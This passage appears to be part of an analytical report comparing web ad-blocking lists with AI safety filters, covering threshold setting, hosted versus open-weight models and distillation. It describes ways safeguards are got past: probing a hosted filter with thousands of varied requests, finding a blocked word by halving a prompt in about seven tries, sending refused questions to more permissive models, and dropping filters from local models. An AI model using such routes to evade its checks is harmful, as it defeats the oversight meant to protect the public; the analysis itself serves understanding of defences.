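If a broken web page is ten times as bad as a missed tracker, a blocker should act only when it is more than about 91% sure that a request is a tracker. If a missed weapons answer is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongly refused question, a filter should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. These ratios are hypothetical, but EasyList's editors and Anthropic have made choices that fit this pattern. The editors fixed wrongful blocks about three times as fast as missed ads. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

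This difference favours classifiers, since developers can set a lower threshold for more dangerous subjects. But few classifiers can reliably distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk. With a threshold that low, a classifier blocks most requests about a subject, so its ability to assess each request separately makes little difference.

Even a minor miss by a filter can have serious consequences for an AI company, which is hard to imagine with a missed tracker. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws.

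Many AI harms, however, are closer to tracking because they build up through repetition. In two weeks, the dating apps sent at least 25,000 people about 2.36 million messages written by Claude. Experience with repairing tracker lists after the fact is therefore more relevant to scams than to weapons.

### Testing the filter and removing it

An advertiser can download EasyList and test new addresses against it in private. To test a filter on an AI company's servers, an attacker has to send it requests, which the company may be able to see. One organisation that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the organisation used the successful techniques in a larger operation. Because Anthropic hosted the filter, it could reconstruct the experiment, though not soon enough to prevent the larger operation.

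A word list is difficult to keep secret even on a company's own servers. If one listed word makes the filter block a 100-word prompt, a user can find it in about seven tries by repeatedly testing half of the remaining words. A classifier scores the whole text, so there may be no single word to find. Keeping the filter on a server therefore protects classifiers more than lists, unless the attacker can download the same classifier and practise on it.

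A company can also update a hosted filter for every user at once, whether it is a list or a classifier, while copies of EasyList update only at their next scheduled download. Both kinds of filter lose this advantage when a developer releases an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers. The filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Criminals have no reason to install one, though a business might do so to protect its customers, as people install ad blockers to protect themselves.

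Bans can't stop people from using these models either. Anthropic banned a user who had built a system for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The user had designed it with Claude, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban interrupted further design work but didn't affect the system. The developer of the chikungunya platform got round Claude's refusals by sending sensitive questions to more permissive models. OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally.

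Someone can also train a new model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic warns that its safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Neither a blocklist nor a classifier protects against a person who runs such a model privately. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests or withhold its most dangerous abilities, but only before they release it.
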